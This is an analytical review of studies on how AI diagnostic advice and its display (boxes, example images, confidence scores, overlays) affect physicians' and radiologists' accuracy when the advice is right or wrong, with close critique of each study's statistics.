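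### Accuracy with each display

Each physician saw only one kind of display. Judging by the number of readings, about 97 saw boxes and about 120 saw example images.

| | Box | Example image | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis with correct advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 1,158 of 1,306 (88.7%) |
| Right diagnosis with wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 107 of 429 (24.9%) |
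| Advice gap | 69 points | 59 points | 64 points |

Across both displays, physicians were right in about 89% of readings when the advice was correct and 25% when it was wrong. No group read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 64-point gap is due to harm from the wrong advice.

The advice gap is 10 points larger with boxes than with example images. In the paper's regression, the effect of correct versus wrong advice depended on the display (adjusted p = 0.01). Of the 10 points, 7.5 come from readers doing better with boxes when the advice was right, a highly significant difference. The other 2.5 come from readers doing worse with boxes when the advice was wrong, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.39). The larger gap therefore doesn't prove that boxes make wrong advice more dangerous.

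Prinster's team rightly says that it may have had too few wrong-advice readings to find a difference. Its table makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The table gives standard errors of about 1 percentage point for the two accuracy figures under wrong advice, but the usual formula gives about 3 points for samples of 191 and 238 readings. The published errors match what the formula gives for all 1,735 readings in the study. With the larger errors, boxes could have made physicians anywhere from 11 points less accurate to 6 points more accurate under wrong advice than example images did.

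At the bad end of that range, boxes do 11 points worse than example images on wrong advice. If they do 7.5 points better on correct advice, they are still better overall when more than about 60% of the advice is correct (11 / (11 + 7.5)). At the measured loss of 2.5 points, they are better overall when more than 25% is correct. This calculation does not compare boxes with having no AI.

Explanations could help physicians notice an AI's mistakes. A physician who sees a box around healthy lung, for example, can check that spot and might conclude that the AI is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites two studies from elsewhere in medicine in which clinicians trusted an AI less when it explained incorrect advice. But of the review's 13 studies of explanations and performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found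 no effect and 2 found that explanations made performance worse. In Prinster's experiment, a box did not help physicians noticeably more than an example image did when the advice was wrong. However, three radiologists had carefully placed the boxes to look realistic, and a real algorithm might put some boxes in places that reveal the error.

### What happened on each film

The paper also gives results for each of the eight films, and they show how different the wrong suggestions were.

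| Film | Correct diagnosis | Wrong suggestion | Right despite wrong advice, box | Right despite wrong advice, example image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Pneumonia beside the heart | 6 of 28 (21%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| 2 | Dislocated collarbone joint | Thickened patch of lung lining | 3 of 23 (13%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| 3 | Hiatus hernia | Normal | 5 of 23 (22%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| 4 | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | 7 of 26 (27%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
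| 5 | Pneumonia | Congested lung veins | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| 6 | Broken rib | Lung nodule | 6 of 27 (22%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| 7 | Fluid in the lungs | Pneumonia | 4 of 24 (17%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| 8 | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | 4 of 19 (21%) | 7 of 39 (18%) |

Physicians who saw boxes did worse on Films 1 and 2 than those who saw example images. On Film 1, which showed a healthy chest, physicians who saw a box around a supposed pneumonia were right about half as often as those who saw a typical pneumonia from another patient. Plausibly, this is because a typical pneumonia looks quite unlike a normal film, so the comparison might make a physician doubt the AI's suggestion, whereas a box draws attention to an area full of overlapping shadows, where it is easy to imagine an abnormality.

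Results on Film 6, which showed a broken rib, were better with the box. If the box around the false nodule was near the fracture, it would have led physicians to look at the right part of the chest even though the advice was wrong.

These explanations may, however, be accounts of differences that arose by chance. The difference on Film 1 is five readings out of 28, on Film 2 it is three right answers against nine, and on Film 6 it is six against two. None of these would be statistically significant even as the only comparison made, and the three were picked from eight films.

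The results with correct advice are more reliable, because each film has about 70 to 100 readings per display. The box helped most where the abnormality was hard to find. On the film with the broken rib, 64% of physicians were right with a box and 46% with an example image. A picture of another patient's broken rib does not show a physician which rib to look at. On the film with the hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm and shows behind the heart, the figures were 97% and 80%. Without these two films, the benefit of boxes falls from 7.5 percentage points to less than 4.

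Six of the eight wrong suggestions replaced the real disease with a different one. Only the hiatus hernia was wrongly labelled "normal", the error a hospital would most fear from a tool used to sort urgent films from the rest. Just 48 readings were done with that false advice, and 10 of them were right.

### "Simple trust"

Boxes did not measurably lower accuracy under wrong advice, so the warning about relying on them rests on a different measure, which Prinster's team calls simple trust. For each reading, the team divided the percentage agreement between the physician's final diagnosis and the AI's by the number of seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a large positive number, quick disagreement gives a large negative number, and slow decisions of either kind give a number near zero. A physician who accepts the advice completely after 20 seconds would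 score about 5, and one who accepts it after 10 seconds would score about 10.

Simple trust was 1.32 higher with boxes than with example images (adjusted p = 0.048). The increase was almost the same for correct advice alone (1.37) and wrong advice alone (1.32). The researchers think a box encourages physicians to rely on the advice without verifying it, which saves time and avoids errors when the AI is right but risks overreliance when it is wrong. Paul Yi, one of the senior authors, says in the RSNA release that both radiologists and non-radiologists tended to trust the diagnosis more quickly when it came with a box.

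However, the measure combines how often physicians accept advice with how quickly they accept it. Physicians spent about 17% less time on advice with boxes, which is unsurprising because looking at a rectangle takes less time than comparing two X-rays and reading some text. When the advice was wrong, they spent an average of 19.6 seconds with a box and 23.5 seconds with an example image. At those speeds, a physician who accepted all advice would score about 5.1 with boxes and 4.3 with example images, despite trusting both equally. Dividing by time also gives heavy weight to the fastest readings. A physician who clicks "accept" after two seconds scores 50, as much as ten physicians combined who each take 20 seconds.

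The measure does not capture verification either, because timing started when the advice appeared, after the physician had opened the film. A radiologist who had carefully diagnosed pneumonia before seeing ChestAId propose it would agree at once and score high on "reliance without verification". So would a physician who had independently made the same mistake as the AI.

The team could separate these possibilities by reporting how often physicians accepted wrong advice with each display and by recording a diagnosis before the advice appeared. The accuracy figures suggest that any rise in acceptance was small, but they are too imprecise to rule out a rise of several points. Physicians spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (p = 0.17), so if they noticed something odd about the wrong ones, it did not slow them down detectably.

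### Stated confidence and specialty

Each suggestion came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The researchers chose these figures at random, so wrong suggestions were no more likely than right ones to have low figures. The experiment therefore could not test whether such figures help physicians catch mistakes, as Gaube and colleagues had suggested they might.

The AI's stated confidence did matter in one comparison. When the advice was correct, the benefit of boxes over example images depended on both that confidence and the physician's specialty (adjusted p = 0.04). Among internal and emergency physicians, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 5 times as high with boxes as with example images when the stated confidence was at least 80%, and practically the same below that. Among radiologists, the odds were about 3 times as high with boxes at low confidence and about 1.7 times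 as high at high confidence, but the second difference was not significant.

Prinster's team suggests that non-radiologists are especially swayed by boxes when the AI's confidence is high, while radiologists are especially sceptical of example images when it is low. The claim about non-radiologists is better supported, because the difference between high and low confidence is large compared with its uncertainty. For radiologists that difference is not large compared with its uncertainty, and the data are compatible with a box helping them equally at every level of confidence.

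The displays also changed with the stated confidence. To make ChestAId realistic, the researchers drew tighter boxes at high confidence and looser ones at low confidence, and chose textbook examples for the confident suggestions and subtler ones for the others. A non-radiologist who did better with a confident box may have been responding to the confidence number, or may have found the abnormality more easily in a smaller box.

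Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from OpenAI's language models, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Readers used the suggestions much better when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82), though the effect was somewhat weaker among experts. Unlike a random figure, a real model's confidence can carry information about whether it is right, which may have helped the readers. The cases included CT, MRI and PET scans as well as X-rays, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chest X-rays alone.

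The 2024 article reports accuracy on wrong advice only for the two specialties combined, so readers can't tell from it whether radiologists resisted ChestAId's mistakes better than the other physicians did. Splitting the 429 wrong-advice readings by specialty, display and confidence level would leave about 54 in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Comparing just the two specialties would be feasible, and the team has put its data in a public repository.

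The article does report usefulness ratings by specialty, and these resemble the 2021 results. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points lower. Radiologists apparently saw a bigger difference between correct and wrong advice, but this does not prove that they acted on it.

Neither the kind of display nor the stated confidence significantly changed how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their diagnosis. The researchers conclude that displays can affect physicians without their being aware of it. This goes a little far, because the researchers did not ask participants whether the display had influenced them, and each participant saw only boxes or only example images, so none could compare the two.

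### Why the advice gap is larger than in 2021

The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice was 64 points in 2024, much larger than the roughly 40 points in the label experiment, though the films and wrong suggestions were the same. In 2024, accuracy was 89% with correct advice and 25% with wrong advice. In the 2021 results, weighted to match the 2024 mix of specialties, it was about 84% and 45%. Most of the change was in accuracy with wrong advice.

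The difference in scoring may explain why accuracy with wrong advice was lower in 2024 than in 2021. In 2021 any disagreement with a wrong suggestion counted as correct, while in 2024 the physician also had to name the right diagnosis. The rule makes little difference when the advice is correct, because agreeing with it is then the right answer under both. If physicians in 2024 rejected wrong suggestions 45% of the time, as in 2021, and named the true disease in a little over half of those cases, accuracy would be 25% with no increase in overreliance. The 75% of wrong-advice readings that ended in error were therefore not all cases of a physician accepting the AI's mistake.

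The results for film 1 suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. The film is normal, so a physician who rejects the false suggestion of pneumonia only has to write "normal", and the stricter rule should make little difference. Yet only 17 of 56 readings (30%) were right. The margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and this suggestion may have been more convincing than average in 2021 as well.

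The answer form may have contributed, because ChestAId's text was already filled in, so readers could accept it with one click but had to start again if they rejected it. But disagreeing took extra work in 2021 too, so the difference in effort was probably modest. The 2024 readers were also less experienced, with a median of three years in practice against an average of about six in 2021. However, a few very senior doctors raise the 2021 average, and most participants in both studies were under 35. Excluding people who failed attention checks should have had the opposite effect, by making the 2024 sample more careful.

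The 2024 physicians also had to open the film before seeing the advice, whereas in 2021 the two appeared together. If seeing the advice first anchors physicians to it, looking at the film first should have offered some protection. The results show no such protection, but the physicians did not have to write down a diagnosis before the advice appeared, and some may have opened the film only briefly.

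Physicians did far worse with wrong advice in both the 2021 and 2024 experiments, but the two results are not independent. Both experiments, like the one in 2023, used the same eight films from one Boston hospital, and the same panel of radiologists supplied the wrong suggestions in 2021 and 2024. If that panel was unusually good at inventing believable mistakes, both experiments overestimate the effect of wrong advice.

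Every suggestion in the 2024 study also came with a box or an example image, while those in the 2021 study had only text. Either kind of explanation may have made the wrong suggestions more convincing, but Prinster's team could not check this because it had no group that saw the advice without an explanation.

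## The same radiologists without AI and with false AI results

Unlike Prinster's team, two other groups also tested readers without advice. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found that readers with computer prompts caught 21% of the cancers the software had left unmarked, while a separate group without prompts caught 46%. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested the same radiologists with and without AI. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with simulated AI results that were wrong on 12 films.

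### Four sessions and a cover story

Half of the 90 films showed biopsy-confirmed lung cancer as a single nodule or mass. The other half came from patients whose CT scans, taken within two weeks of the X-ray, showed no nodule or mass. For each film, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan, so a false positive meant an unnecessary scan and a false negative meant a missed cancer.

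Six radiologists at Rhode Island Hospital, with 1 to 14 years of experience, took part between September 2020 and January 2022. Each had four sessions, at least a month apart and nearly four months apart on average. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a supposed AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of each film, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, had made up these results, which were the same in all three sessions. He gave 8 healthy films a false "Abnormal" and 4 cancer films a false "Normal".

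The researchers kept the AI results the same and changed only the context in which the radiologists saw them. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI company keeps its results in the patient's file, and in another that it deletes them. Of the five radiologists in the final analysis, three began with the "kept" version and two with the "deleted" version. In the last session, the researchers told all the radiologists that the company kept its results, and a white box marked the suspicious area on every film with an AI result of "Abnormal".

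The radiologists believed they were evaluating several companies' programs, a different one in each session. The researchers told them that each program had an AUC above 0.85 (the simulated one had 0.87) and, falsely, that senior colleagues would compare their scores. Anyone who suspected planted errors would have checked the AI more carefully than usual. The researchers excluded one radiologist who guessed that the experimenter might be interested in the radiologist's behaviour and who had not noticed the difference between kept and deleted results. All six participants also co-authored the paper. They didn't know the study's real purpose while they were reading, but they were colleagues from a single hospital.

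### Errors on the 12 films

The table gives the error rates on the films with false AI results, with 95% intervals. The p-values compare each session with the one without AI.

| | No AI | Kept, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives (4 cancer films, AI result "Normal") | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9), p = 0.006 | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1), p = 0.009 | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6), p = 0.02 |
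| False positives (8 healthy films, AI result "Abnormal") | 51.4% (19.4 to 82.3) | 86.0% (67.5 to 94.8), p = 0.01 | 80.5% (59.0 to 92.2), p = 0.008 | 80.5% (52.7 to 93.8), p = 0.052 |

When the AI results stayed on file and there was no box, accuracy was 30 percentage points lower than in unaided reading on the cancer films and 35 points lower on the healthy ones. Differences in skill between groups cannot explain this, because each radiologist served as his or her own control. Nor can practice, which should have reduced errors in the later sessions. According to the abstract, all the differences from unaided reading were significant at p < 0.05, but the difference for false positives with a box just missed that threshold.

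These percentages come from very few readings. In each session, the five radiologists made 20 readings of the four cancer films and 40 of the eight healthy films. The percentages are estimates from a mixed-effects model, so they don't have to match whole numbers of readings, and 2.7% of 20 is about half a reading. In round numbers, the radiologists missed a cancer at most once without AI, and six or seven times when a false "Normal" was kept on file.

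A crude check supports that rise. If six readings changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time. The evidence for differences between the three AI sessions is much weaker. The fall in false negatives from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box has a reported p-value of 0.04, but only two or three readings changed. If three readings changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance 25% of the time. The smaller p-value depends on the statistical model's assumptions about how readers and films vary, and five readers and four films are too few to test those assumptions. False positives fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, or by about two readings, both when the company deleted its results and when it added a box, yet the p-value is 0.03 for deletion and 0.19 for the box.

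The choice of films may also have exaggerated the harm. According to a supplement to the paper by Bernstein and colleagues, Atalay picked four cancers with small or subtle nodules from the films that the radiologists had read more accurately in the first session. The radiologists had missed only 2.7% of these without AI, compared with 11.7% of the other 41 cancers. Subtle nodules ought to be harder to see, so the low miss rate was probably partly luck, and the radiologists would have missed a few more on a second reading without AI. If the true miss rate without AI was about 12%, false AI results raised it by 21 percentage points rather than 30 without a box, and by 9 rather than 18 with one.

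The researchers think the selection instead made the measured effect smaller, because a radiologist who reads a film well alone should be harder to mislead. They therefore expect larger effects in a hospital. Both arguments are reasonable, and the data don't show which matters more. An extra unaided session, used only to choose the films, would have removed the problem.

### Why the radiologists already raised false alarms on half the healthy films

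Without AI, the radiologists' false-positive rate was 51.4% on the eight films, compared with 22.7% on the other 37 healthy films. The eight were harder because Atalay chose films with crowded blood vessels or overlapping shadows, so that a false "Abnormal" would not arouse suspicion. This seems to conflict with his stated preference for films that the group had read well, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

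The task also encouraged false alarms. The radiologists had no patient history and no side view of the chest. The researchers had told them that every patient was a smoker aged 55 to 75 and that the set contained more disease than usual. An unnecessary CT scan had no consequences in the experiment, while a missed cancer would have looked bad in front of senior colleagues. The interval around 51.4% runs from 19% to 82%, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often radiologists in general would have called these films abnormal.

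Because of this high starting point, the false-positive rate could not rise by more than 49 points. It rose by 35 in the session with kept results and no box, which means that the false "Abnormal" reversed about 70% of the answers that had been right. The false "Normal" reversed about 31% of the right answers on the cancer films. (Both figures assume that no radiologist corrected an earlier mistake after seeing the false result.)

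The radiologists resisted false reassurance better than false alarms, but this difference may come from the films and not from the type of error. They had read the cancer films almost perfectly without AI, while the healthy films were ambiguous. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), Bernstein says that AI will contradict radiologists more often on ambiguous cases, where they are probably easier to mislead. He had not expected AI to mislead them on the clearer cases too.

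A recent mammography experiment led by University of Nottingham researchers found the reverse pattern. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, close to the 30-point loss in the chest X-ray experiment. But on healthy cases the tool wrongly marked, their specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

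One possible reason is that the tool printed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, where the marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. Bernstein's radiologists saw only the word "Abnormal". If this explanation is right, the harm from a false positive depends a good deal on whether the tool shows how uncertain the result is, though breast and chest X-rays differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

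The radiologists' own confidence was also not much of a warning sign. On the eight healthy films, it was 3.9 on a five-point scale without AI and between 3.8 and 4.0 with a false "Abnormal". On the four cancer films, it was 4.3 without AI and rose to 4.6 with a false "Normal" in the session with deleted results (p < 0.0001). It did not change significantly in the two sessions with kept results.

### The other 78 films

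On the 78 films with correct AI results, the radiologists did better in all three AI sessions than without AI, and each improvement was statistically significant. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the published percentages, combine these results with the errors on the 12 planted films to show how an average radiologist would do on the whole set.

| | No AI | Kept, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept, box |
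|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, AI correct (41 films) | 88.3% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| Healthy films cleared, AI correct (37 films) | 77.3% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Cancers missed, out of all 45 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Unnecessary CT scans, out of all 45 healthy films | 12.5 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The radiologists missed fewer cancers with the AI than without it, even though it led them to miss some that they had caught alone. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the session without AI always came first and all four sessions used the same films.

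The earlier break-even calculation can now use real radiologists' accuracy. On the 12 films with false AI results, accuracy fell from about 65% without AI to 32% when the AI results were kept and no box was shown. On the other 78 films, it rose from about 83% to 93%. The AI therefore helps on average if more than roughly 78% of its results are correct, or 69% with the box. The simulated AI was right on 87% of the films. A real hospital would need a different calculation, because far fewer than half of its patients have lung cancer and false alarms would greatly outnumber detected cancers.

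### The puzzle of the box

The box reduced false negatives even on films where it did not appear. No box appeared when the AI result was "Normal", so the four cancer films with a false "Normal" looked the same in the box session as in the other session with kept results. Yet the estimated miss rate was 20.7% in the box session and 33.0% in the other.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists got less tired because the boxes left them less of each abnormal film to search, so they had more energy to examine the films without a box and to contradict the AI when it was wrong.

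The order of the sessions could explain this more simply. The researchers always put the box session last so that the boxes would not reveal where the cancers were before the other sessions. By then each radiologist had read every film three times. Although months had passed between readings, a radiologist who had once noticed a faint nodule beside the heart might well notice it sooner the next time, even without a box.

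Neither explanation fits all of the data well. If the radiologists had more attention to spare, or knew the films better, they should also have improved on the 37 healthy films with a correct "Normal", which had no box either. Their accuracy on those films was 90.7% in the box session and 89.7% without the box (p = 0.97). Chance remains a plausible explanation, because only two or three readings changed. Randomising the order of all three AI sessions would have separated the effect of the box from the effect of practice.

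Eye tracking measures attention more directly. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues at Jichi Medical University in Japan recorded where three radiologists looked while they read 180 chest X-rays with and without simulated AI boxes (*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, 2025). When a box was correctly placed, the radiologists found the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but took 4.9 seconds longer overall, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The saved-attention account requires the boxes to reduce the search, and they didn't. But everyone read with the boxes first, so the radiologists may have been faster without them because it was their second reading.

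In the Nottingham mammography experiment, the readers looked slightly less at cancers that the AI had left unmarked, making 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. The researchers, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. If the readers had used spare attention to check the unmarked films, the fixation rate should have risen instead, although the drop was tiny.

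### One fast reader

Matsumoto and colleagues also report accuracy on 12 films where the AI failed to mark a nodule and on 12 healthy films where it drew a false box, usually around overlapping ribs or a nipple shadow. They had told the radiologists that the AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. They compared readings with boxes to readings without AI, so the results can't show the effect of adding a box to the word "Abnormal". The table shows correct readings out of 12.

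| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked nodule, with AI | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Same films, without AI | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| False box on a healthy film, with AI | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Same films, without AI | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Median reading time with AI, correctly boxed films | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |

Almost all of the harm was to one radiologist's readings. That radiologist spent about five seconds on each film and gave the same answer as the AI on 95% of them. Between them, the other two got three more readings wrong on the false boxes and three more right on the unmarked nodules than they had without AI. Three people are too few to show whether reading fast leads to overreliance or whether deciding to trust the AI leads radiologists to read fast. But an average over the three would not describe any of them well, and the same may be true of Bernstein's five radiologists,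 whose individual results the paper does not give.

### Results kept on file or deleted

When the radiologists believed that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, they accepted the false ones a little more often. The false positive rate was 86.0% when results were kept and 80.5% when they were deleted (p = 0.03). The false negative rates were 33.0% and 26.7%, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues attribute the pattern to caution about lawsuits, since agreeing with the AI seems safer when a disagreement would be on record. Grayson Baird, the study's statistician, told The Brown Daily Herald that a radiologist could correctly overrule the AI a hundred times and still have the one mistake used against them.

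The fear has some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a later experiment, led by Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

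These verdicts suggest that if radiologists fear lawsuits, a record should increase their agreement with false positives more than with false negatives. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an "Abnormal" has missed a disease that the AI found, which is the situation jurors punished most, while one who wrongly overrules a "Normal" has ordered an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in court. In the chest X-ray experiment, the two increases were about the same size, 5.5 and 6.3 points, but they represent about two readings and one reading, respectively, so the data neither support nor contradict fear of lawsuits as the explanation.

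The instructions allow another interpretation, which is that the radiologists may have worried more about looking foolish in front of their colleagues than about a lawsuit. In the sessions with kept results, the researchers said they would keep both the radiologists' answers and the AI's, and they showed a sample evaluation sheet with the two sets side by side. In the session with deleted results, the AI column of that sheet read "not recorded". The researchers acknowledge that no one in the experiment faced real legal consequences.

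On this evidence, a hospital would be unwise to delete AI results. It would lose the records it needs to check how often the tool is wrong, for an effect of about two readings in 40. Bernstein's jury experiments suggest other ways to ease the pressure to agree with the AI. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment on a missed brain bleed, in which 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the CT scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice.

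## Radiologists reading with real algorithms

In the Rhode Island experiment, Atalay chose which 12 films would be shown with a false AI result, but a real algorithm makes mistakes mostly on films that radiologists also find hard.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested two versions of a nodule detector, one trained on a full data set and the other on a tenth of it. They used 120 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) gives each version's accuracy on X-rays of low, intermediate and high difficulty. The published margins of error are consistent with groups of 82, 20 and 18 X-rays, which makes it possible to calculate the number of mistakes in each group.

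| Difficulty | Films | Mistakes, well-trained version | Mistakes, poorly trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 0 | 4 |
| Intermediate | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| High | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| All | 120 | 14 (12%) | 28 (23%) |

Suppose a radiologist never looks at the AI and correctly reads 90% of the easy films, 60% of the intermediate ones and 30% of the hard ones. She would score 81% on the films that the well-trained version got right and 36% on the films it got wrong. Her advice gap would be 45 points, larger than the 40 points in the 2021 label experiment, even though the AI had no effect on her.

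Few studies of real algorithms compare readers' accuracy with and without AI on only the films the AI got wrong, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect of wrong advice. Wrong advice is also scarce. In one study with 15 readers for each version of an algorithm, the well-trained version gave wrong advice in only about 210 of 1,800 readings, even though the films included far more cancer than a hospital would see.

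### A nodule detector trained well and trained badly

The readers in Seoul were 20 thoracic radiologists with 5 to 18 years of experience and 10 residents with two or three years. All of them first read the 120 films without AI. Lee's team then divided them into two groups that had performed equally well, and each group read the films again with one version of the detector. The readers did not know that there were two versions. Both groups read every film twice, so practice cannot explain a difference between them, though it might explain one in Bernstein's experiment.

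The readers' AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the well-trained AI and stayed at 0.75 with the poorly trained one. A stricter measure, which also requires readers to mark the right spot, rose from 0.71 to 0.79 with the well-trained AI and from 0.70 to 0.72 with the poorly trained one. Readers with the well-trained AI found 63% of the cancers, up from 53%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%.

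Lee and colleagues also measured how often readers changed their original reading to follow the AI's suggestion, which they call susceptibility. Readers did this in 224 of 334 cases (67%) with the well-trained version and in 229 of 386 (59%) with the poorly trained one. The 334 and 386 are presumably the readings in which the reader's first answer differed from the AI's, about a fifth of the total in each group. The difference between 67% and 59% has a p-value of about 0.03 if every reading is treated as independent, but this overstates the evidence because 30 people made all the readings.

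Gaube's team called physicians susceptible if they accepted two wrong suggestions, so susceptibility in that study meant only making mistakes. In the Seoul study, it also includes correcting a reading after looking again at the place the AI marked and seeing a tumour, so high susceptibility to a good detector is mostly beneficial.

Chang Min Park, who led the study, attributes the higher figure to trust, saying in the RSNA release that people are more susceptible to an AI that performs well. That may be right, but the better detector also marked more real tumours, and a reader shown a real tumour has a reason to change the answer regardless of trust. The study would need to report susceptibility separately for correct and wrong suggestions to distinguish these explanations.

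The poorly trained version probably did a good deal of harm, even though the group's accuracy stayed the same. When a reader changes their answer about whether a film shows cancer, the change either corrects an error or introduces one. If 229 readings changed and accuracy did not, about half of the changes must have been from right to wrong. That would be roughly 115 correct readings abandoned, seven or eight per reader, assuming that nothing else changed between the sessions.

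The published images show one of them. A thoracic radiologist with 17 years of experience read a chest X-ray from a 65-year-old man's health check-up and marked a mass in the upper right lung as cancer. The poorly trained AI classified the X-ray as normal, and at the second reading, with that result on the screen, the radiologist called it normal too. A CT scan showed a 3 cm mass, and pathologists confirmed an invasive adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer.

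In the companion case, correct AI advice led a radiologist with 16 years of experience to change a wrong reading. The radiologist had called a 71-year-old man's film normal, but the well-trained AI marked a possible cancer with 89% confidence. The man had a 6.8 cm tumour low in the right lung, where it overlapped the diaphragm on the film. Lee's team chose both cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen.

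Nearly all the wrong advice in this study consisted of missed cancers. The published accuracies imply that the well-trained version of the algorithm missed 14 of the 63 cancers and the poorly trained version missed 27. The study therefore provides little evidence about false alarms, which most easily misled the radiologists in Bernstein's study.

The study's own figures cast doubt on Park's conclusion that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do. The readers had found 53% of the cancers and cleared 88% of the healthy films, so they were right on about 70% of films. The poorly trained AI was right on 77% and still did not help. This comparison uses yes-or-no answers, and an AUC for the AI alone might give a different ranking. To help, an AI has to be right on films that the radiologist gets wrong, not just on the easy ones, and the poorly trained version failed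 on 24 of the 38 harder films.

The 77% is also close to the break-even share calculated from Bernstein's findings, where AI without a box helped on average only if at least about 78% of its results were correct. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the films, readers and displays all differed.

Lee and colleagues found no association between readers' characteristics and their accuracy when using the AI. The characteristics included reading experience, experience of AI, attitudes to AI and score on a scale of persistence called Grit. Accuracy was associated with an accurate first reading and a correct AI suggestion. One of the study's five authors works at Lunit, a Seoul company that sells AI for medical images.

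### Text alone against text with a score and an overlay

*Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), a study at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, varied what a single algorithm displayed on the screen. The algorithm was a commercial product from Annalise.ai that is cleared for use in Australia and Europe and can report 124 findings on a chest X-ray. The paper declares no funding.

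Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, read 140 films without AI and with each of three AI displays, with four weeks between readings. The first display gave the AI's finding as text. The second added a confidence score, and the third also coloured the suspicious area on the film. The radiologists had 25 seconds for each film. The intervals in the table are rough estimates calculated from the published p-values.

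| Display | AUC | Change from no AI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | | |
| Text only | 0.87 | +0.05 (p < 0.001) | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 (p = 0.46) | −0.18 to +0.08 |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 (p = 0.66) | −0.11 to +0.07 |

Performance improved only with the display that showed text alone, but eight of the ten radiologists preferred the one that showed the most information. In a statement from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, Tang warns against designing displays based solely on what users prefer.

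The preference result is clear, but the ranking of the displays is less certain. A gain of 0.05 had a tiny p-value, while a loss of 0.05 with the score had a p-value of 0.46, so the results with the score must have been several times as variable. Because the same people read the same films, this suggests that a few radiologists did very badly with the score while others did fine. The study found no significant loss with the two fuller displays, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a large one.

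The AUCs pool the films the AI got right with those it got wrong, 140 in all, so the study can't show whether the fuller displays made radiologists follow wrong advice more often. The product showed a score and an overlay only for positive findings, and when it missed a nodule, no display drew attention to that nodule. Any advantage of plain text must therefore have come mainly from films where the AI reported something, correctly or not.

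Time pressure is one plausible reason. Matsumoto's radiologists took almost five seconds longer on films with correct boxes, which is nearly a fifth of the time allowed in Melbourne. Another possibility is that a coloured patch makes a false finding look more convincing than a line of text does. Separate results for correct and incorrect AI advice would help distinguish the two explanations, since lost time should worsen readings in both cases, but a convincing false patch should do so only when the AI is wrong.

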